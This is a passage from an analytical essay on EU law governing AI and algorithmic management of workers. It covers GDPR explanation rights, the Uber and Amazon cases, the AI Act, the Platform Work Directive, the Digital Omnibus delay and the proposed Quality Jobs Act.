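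Drivers went to court over this before most employees did. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to tell several drivers more about how it had decided to deactivate their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that the review was more than symbolic.

The EU Court of Justice largely settled the matter on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check found that she could not afford it. The court held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the system worked and how it arrived at their result. The company must describe in plain terms the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data, and cannot just supply a complex formula. Showing how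 different data would have changed the result may be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

This comes close to what Ponce Del Castillo asked for, and the court shared her view that handing over the mathematics is not an explanation. A worker dismissed by software could now ask how many more items an hour they would have needed to keep the job.

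However, the right covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person, which leaves a large gap for workers. If an Amazon manager reads the weekly figures and then decides to give a warning, the worker can still see the data but has no clear right under the GDPR to the manager's reasons. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, which treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself when a lender relies heavily on it. A productivity score that managers always follow might also count as an automated decision, though *SCHUFA* did not concern employment.

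### Safety around machines

Ponce Del Castillo's fifth protection is mainly about robots. A machine should detect that a person is present, keep to its own workspace and avoid collisions. She also wants manufacturers and employers to consider ergonomics, worker feedback, cybersecurity, and privacy from the design stage onwards.

Little of this applies to a handheld scanner. The closest the CNIL came was a security finding that Amazon protected its video surveillance software with a weak password and let several users share one account. The greater danger to a warehouse worker's health is probably the pace of work. The CNIL wrote that the scanners put employees "under continuous pressure", but treated this as a data protection problem and used it to help set the fine.

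The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety and health at work covers the pace of work. Employers must assess the risks of work and adapt it to the individual, with particular attention to monotonous tasks and a "predetermined work-rate", a термin that fits productivity targets well. Ponce Del Castillo does not discuss this directive, although it would have given her a firmer basis for protecting workers' health than the rules on product safety.

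### Autonomy and the final decision

Ponce Del Castillo uses "autonomy" to mean that workers use a machine's output but make the final decision themselves. A quality inspector, for example, could pass a part that the software had rejected. She also wants companies to preserve workers' tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and rarely write down, and to help transfer it to the machine. She does not consider whether this transfer could make workers easier to replace.

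No law Ponce Del Castillo cites gives workers the final decision. Article 22 of the GDPR comes closest, but it protects the person who is the subject of a decision, and the human who intervenes is normally a manager. It gives the inspector no right to overrule the software. In Amazon's warehouses, Article 22 could stop software from dismissing a packer on its own, unless an exception applied. It would not let the packer decide how fast to pack.

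Within those limits, the article can be powerful. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. The case began in 2020, when the French Ligue des droits de l'Homme (Human Rights League) complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), Uber suspended drivers over suspected fraud and blocked them, sometimes permanently, over low customer ratings, without any human involvement. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* places the practice between 2018 and 2022.

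The fine is the second-largest under the GDPR so far, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber says that its policies include human reviews and that it will appeal. The drivers did not need to prove they were employees, since the GDPR protects anyone whose data a company processes.

Human involvement can still be minimal. Lewis Silkin's *Amazon fined for excessive and illegal employee monitoring* (2024) reports that in 2022 an Amazon executive told the British parliament that workers can lose their jobs for missing targets. If a manager signs each of those dismissals but always follows the figures, the signature gives the worker little protection.

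### AI literacy

The last protection, AI literacy, is the furthest from existing law. Ponce Del Castillo observes that companies retrain staff in their own interest, and that learning to operate a system is not enough. Workers also need to step back and judge how it affects their job and anticipate how it will affect their career. She wants schools, unions and employers to help teach this, and worker representatives to point out new digital risks.

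A packer at Amazon would then know not only how to use the scanner but also that a ten-minute pause creates a record, who sees it and how it might affect her weekly appraisal. The GDPR required Amazon to provide some of this information, but the CNIL found that until April 2020 the company had not made sure temporary workers received its privacy policy before it began collecting their data. A company can also comply by handing over a document that few people read, and in 2020 no EU law obliged it to make sure workers understood the system.

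### The other laws

Ponce Del Castillo also reviews EU laws on products, liability and cybersecurity. The table shows what has happened to five of them.

| Law in 2020 | The gap she saw | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Directive | Producers assessed safety only when a product went on sale, though learning software can change later | Replaced by Regulation (EU) 2023/988, in application since December 2024 |
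| Machinery Directive | Doubts about robots that share a space with people, connected machines and AI | Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 takes over in January 2027 |
| Directive on the use of work equipment | Collaborative robots, exoskeletons and wearables bring new physical and psychosocial risks | Not replaced |
| Product Liability Directive | Victims struggle to prove what caused the damage, and it was unclear whether software is a product | Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
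| Network security (NIS) Directive | Employers could use security as an excuse for secrecy or more surveillance | Replaced by Directive (EU) 2022/2555 in October 2024 |

Ponce Del Castillo was right that most of these laws needed an update, but some of the new versions help workers more than others. The machinery regulation does the most for her fifth protection. It covers machines whose behaviour changes as they learn, and it requires manufacturers to consider both the risk of collision and the psychological stress of working alongside a machine. The product safety regulation mainly protects consumers.

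The new liability directive treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. This will give a worker injured by a faulty robot a better chance against its manufacturer. The directive compensates for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or data, but not for lost employment alone, so it will not help a worker who loses a job because of a faulty score. The Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

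Legislators did not take up her point about cybersecurity. The new directive extends security duties to many more organisations, but it gives workers no right to learn which AI tools their employer uses. The EU has replaced all of the five laws except the directive on work equipment, which is the only one written specifically for the workplace.

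## How the brief was received and what became law

The clearest documented use of the brief is in a draft union resolution that the ETUC's executive committee received in December 2022. The draft called for an EU directive on algorithmic systems at work. In it, the ETUC (2022) traced its 2020 position on AI to "scientific work and evidence", and the footnote lists Ponce Del Castillo's 2018 and 2020 briefs.

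The ETUC's citation is modest evidence of influence, because the ETUC set up the institute that published the brief. It shows that Ponce Del Castillo's work reached the people she wrote it for, but it is little evidence that the work persuaded anyone else. An Australian online bibliography also lists the brief, but the listing is no evidence of who read it. No direct rebuttal is known. Employers' organisations have argued against new law on AI at work, but they oppose the idea of a directive, which the brief did not propose.

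### The ETUC's 2020 resolution

The position cited in the footnote is the ETUC's *Resolution on the European strategies on artificial intelligence and data* (2020), which its executive committee adopted on 2 July, less than five months after the brief. Both texts put the precautionary principle above the innovation principle, express doubt that voluntary guidelines achieve much, and call for AI literacy. Both also call for unions to take workers' problems to data protection authorities, and they use the same news report about Amazon's automatic dismissals. These similarities don't show who influenced whom, because the brief itself cites ETUC statements from 2016 and 2020.

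The resolution also asks for several things that the brief does not:

- new EU law for AI, where the brief relied mainly on updating existing law
- high-risk status for any AI that affects workers' rights or working conditions
- a reversed burden of proof, so that the employer and not the worker would have to prove its case in a liability dispute
- free access to a system's source code before an employer introduces it
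- a ban on intrusive surveillance technologies, including facial recognition, predictive analytics and chip implants, with narrow exceptions set by law or collective agreement

Some of these differences come from timing. The ETUC was responding to the final White Paper, with its clause on employment, while Ponce Del Castillo had worked from the leaked draft. They disagree about source code, because she thought it often doesn't show what an algorithm is for. The ETUC was stricter on surveillance than she was in 2020, though she later became stricter too.

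### From updated laws to a separate directive

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. In June, Ponce Del Castillo responded with another ETUI policy brief, *The AI Regulation: entering an AI regulatory winter?*, which asked for a separate directive on AI in employment. In the 2020 brief, sixteen months earlier, she had thought that updating existing legislation could be enough.

She gave her reasons in *Artificial intelligence: filling the gaps*, an article for the website Social Europe in early 2022. The Commission had framed its proposal as product safety law, so employment was outside its scope. The proposal listed recruitment, promotion, dismissal and monitoring as high-risk uses, but gave workers no specific protection. She saw two ways forward: adding protective amendments to the AI Act, which might not be enough, or adopting complementary rules for the workplace.

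The ETUC explained the legal problem more fully in its 2022 draft. The Commission had based the AI Act on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which serves the single market and does not extend to the rights and interests of employees. The ETUC wanted a directive based on Article 153, which allows the EU to set minimum standards for working conditions. It also feared that the AI Act would stop member states from restricting AI at work. The final text addressed this by letting the EU and member states keep or adopt laws that are more favourable to workers.

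The 2022 article also has seven points, but some have changed. Ponce Del Castillo replaces the separate heading on safety around machines with a call for employers to assess the risks of an AI system before they introduce it. Workers' representatives would help decide how serious the risks are and what to do about them. She also no longer accepts case-by-case justification for the most invasive monitoring. Where employers use data on behaviour, biometrics or emotions, she now wants the law to ban "such practices".

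In 2020 Ponce Del Castillo wanted to revise or enlarge Article 88, the GDPR's one article on employment. Two years later she put more weight on using the rights already in the regulation, and suggested that labour inspectors might have a role. She also proposed extending the right to explanation to any decision that harms a worker and is "supported by" an algorithm, so the right would still apply when a manager signed off on the decision.

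These are improvements. The risk assessment in particular addresses an objection to the 2020 brief, that a formal right does little for a worker who is afraid to complain. Representatives who see the system before it is introduced don't have to wait for someone to be harmed before they act. By the end of the year, some of her wording was in the ETUC's draft, whose passage on AI literacy repeats her article almost word for word.

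### The AI Act and the Platform Work Directive

In 2024 the EU adopted two laws that relate directly to Ponce Del Castillo's list. The AI Act covers AI in every sector. The Platform Work Directive (EU) 2024/2831 covers people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers, and applies to automated systems whether or not they use AI.

| Protection in the brief | AI Act | Platform Work Directive | Gap in ordinary employment |
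|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Leaves this to the GDPR | Platforms may not process private conversations or collect data while a person is off work | No comparable list of forbidden data |
| Surveillance | Bans most emotion recognition at work; monitoring performance with AI is high-risk | Platforms must disclose monitoring | No general ban on intrusive monitoring |
| Purpose of algorithms | Providers must tell employers what a system is for | Platforms must disclose the main criteria behind automated decisions | No general right to know the criteria |
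| Explanation | Right to an explanation of high-risk AI's role in a decision | Explanation and human review, with written reasons for serious decisions | No such right if the software is not high-risk AI and a human decides |
| Safety | Covered AI in machinery until the 2026 amendments | Platforms must assess physical and psychosocial risks to employees | General safety law, with no specific duty on algorithmic management |
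| Autonomy | Human oversight of high-risk AI | A human must decide to suspend or close an account | The final decision stays with management |
| AI literacy | Duty on employers, softened in 2026 | Training for staff who oversee the systems | No right to learn how AI will affect one's job |

Under the AI Act, the software that the supermarket uses to decide promotions is high-risk if it is AI and profiles employees. If so, the supermarket will have to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using it, and have a competent person oversee it. An employee who is passed over will be able to ask what part the software played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right applies even when a manager made the final choice, unlike the GDPR right that the Court of Justice confirmed in 2025.

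If the same supermarket instead drew up its rosters with a program that follows fixed rules written by its own staff, a cashier might find the shifts just as hard to predict or contest. But the program probably would not count as AI under the Act, so none of these duties would apply. The ETUC had asked for a directive that covered systems "with and without AI", which would include programs like this one.

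The ban on emotion recognition, which has applied since February 2025, comes closest to the outright prohibitions that unions want. Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. This rules out one of the ETUC's examples, software that rates the mood of call centre staff from the way they speak. But the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, so it may not apply to a program that searches written messages for signs of frustration.

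The brief and the Act use the term "AI literacy" differently. In the Act, it concerns staff who operate or use AI on the company's behalf, such as a recruiter who works with a ranking tool and should understand its limits. A warehouse packer who is only scored by a system has a much weaker claim to training, although Ponce Del Castillo had such workers in mind.

Little of her 2022 request about risk assessments made it into the Act either. The Act requires a fundamental rights assessment mainly from public bodies and companies that provide public services, and it does not guarantee workers' representatives a part in it. Platforms, by contrast, must seek the views of workers and their representatives when they assess the effects of automated systems on personal data.

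In general, a courier now has better protection on paper than a warehouse employee. A human must make any decision by a platform to close a courier's account, and the courier is entitled to written reasons and a review. These protections depend largely on national governments, which must write the directive into national law. The deadline was 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026), which also reports a call for states to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively". Where a government is late, a courier generally cannot rely on the directive in a lawsuit against a private company.

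### The Digital Omnibus on AI

Most of the AI Act's duties for employers have not started. They were due on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the date for high-risk employment systems to 2 December 2027, almost eight years after the brief. The regulation also softened the duty on AI literacy, which had applied since February 2025.

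The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025. It argued that the technical standards companies needed were late, that some member states had not yet named their supervisory authorities, and that applying the rules anyway would raise the cost of compliance. The argument about standards has some force, since companies cannot follow standards that do not exist yet. But it also shows a drawback of relying on standards bodies, since their lateness held up the law.

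Unions objected most specifically to the Omnibus taking machinery out of the part of the AI Act that applies directly. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026), Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani, both senior officials of the ETUC, describe a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise a person, and the brake never engages. The driver and safety representative have no record from which to find out why. Ståhl and Romani argue that the change has left safeguards against such failures uncertain.

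The Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent safeguards into the Machinery Regulation. Manufacturers can follow AI Act standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee. The forklift will still be regulated, because the Machinery Regulation itself covers some risks of machines that learn. It is uncertain how much of the AI Act's more specific protection the Commission will carry over.

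Ponce Del Castillo later defended existing laws as well as asking for better ones. She criticised the wider Digital Omnibus package, which also deals with data law, in an article subtitled "Eroding Worker Protection and Rights". The summary on Social Europe calls the Commission's simplification "a deregulatory intervention" that weakens workers' rights over their data.

### Do employees need another law?

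Employers' organisations argue that no new directive is needed. *AI at work*, a set of questions and answers from Technology Industries of Finland, makes their case in the most detail and argues that Europe has no "AI Wild West". It says the AI Act already bans the worst practices and requires human oversight, the GDPR limits what data employers may collect, and EU laws on equality, health and safety, and consultation apply whatever technology a company uses. It argues that a new directive would at best repeat these rules and at worst contradict them, and that companies would face 27 versions because each member state would implement it differently.

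Technology Industries of Finland also worries about small companies, which already struggle with EU law on data and AI, and fears that consultation duties could become a veto. It adds that, because the GDPR defines personal data so broadly, a directive meant for personnel software could also restrict industrial AI.

The complaint about complexity is fair, since an employer that buys one scheduling tool may have to check it against the AI Act, the GDPR, national labour law and a collective agreement. But the claim that nothing is missing depends on a generous reading of existing law. The Finnish employers write that the GDPR lets workers "veto" any kind of automated decision-making, but Article 22 does not cover decisions in which a manager plays a real part. They also write that employers must hear employees or their representatives before processing their data. The GDPR requires this only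 "where appropriate", as part of an impact assessment.

Their example of enforcement is also outdated. They cite the CNIL's fine on Amazon as proof that the GDPR already forbids very detailed monitoring, but the Council of State has since accepted the disputed indicators.

On the other side, the labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that a system can comply with the GDPR and still set unreasonable targets, schedule people unfairly or put them under excessive pressure. They want workers to know which systems their employer uses and which criteria matter. They also call for risk assessments before and during use, independent human review, a ban on intrusive surveillance and a duty to suspend harmful systems. Employers would remain responsible for software they buy from others.

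The unions insist on bargaining as well as consultation, since workers have no real influence if they hear about a system only shortly before it is installed. The ETUC's *The EU needs a Dedicated Directive on Algorithmic Management and AI* also calls for bargaining, with unions and employers negotiating rules on data collection, surveillance and the introduction of AI. The two sides disagree most on this point, because the unions regard bargaining as a say in how work is organised, while the Finnish employers see it as a possible veto over technology.

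There is a little evidence on whether involving workers slows companies down. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German companies, where consulting workers preserved the productivity gains and improved the quality of jobs. The result does not support the fear that consultation necessarily reduces output, but three companies in a country with a long tradition of works councils cannot settle the question for Europe.

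In an October 2026 Eurobarometer survey, also cited by Aloisi and De Stefano, 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies in the EU said they used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% listed performance monitoring among their current uses. The 42% includes companies that use AI for purposes unrelated to managing staff, and the survey excluded the largest employers, so it doesn't show how many workers are managed by algorithms. The results do suggest that the issue is not limited to couriers and warehouse staff.

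### The Quality Jobs Act

The European Parliament agreed with the unions that a law was needed. In a December 2025 resolution, it called for a directive on digitalisation, AI and algorithmic management at work, according to Pape's *Towards a quality jobs act*, a July 2026 briefing from the Parliament's research service. The directive would ensure transparency, human oversight, data protection, and information and consultation for workers, and protect their autonomy and mental health. Parliament cannot propose legislation itself, so the resolution is a formal request for the Commission to propose one.

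Pape also finds more gaps than the Finnish employers do. The AI Act puts fewer obligations on users of high-risk systems than on their suppliers, and the GDPR is open to dispute on when an employer may monitor its staff. BusinessEurope, the main employers' federation at EU level, told the Commission that job quality in Europe is generally good, and it warns that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness.

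The Commission's response is the planned Quality Jobs Act, which Ursula von der Leyen announced in September 2025. It has consulted the social partners twice, as EU law requires for legislation of this kind. Twelve trade unions and 22 employers' organisations took part in the first round, and the second ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists five areas for action: algorithmic management, health and safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement. On algorithmic management, the Commission aims to make automated decisions more transparent and "human-centred", and to protect employees from excessive monitoring.

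The Commission had not adopted a proposal by 30 November 2026, when Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that Roxana Mînzatu, the executive vice-president in charge, hoped to do so in early December. A proposal would only open negotiations between the Parliament and the member states' governments, and some of its contents might be dropped. The Platform Work Directive took five years from the Commission's proposal to the deadline for member states to put it into national law. At that pace, an employee in a shop or a warehouse would not get comparable rights until about the end of 2031.
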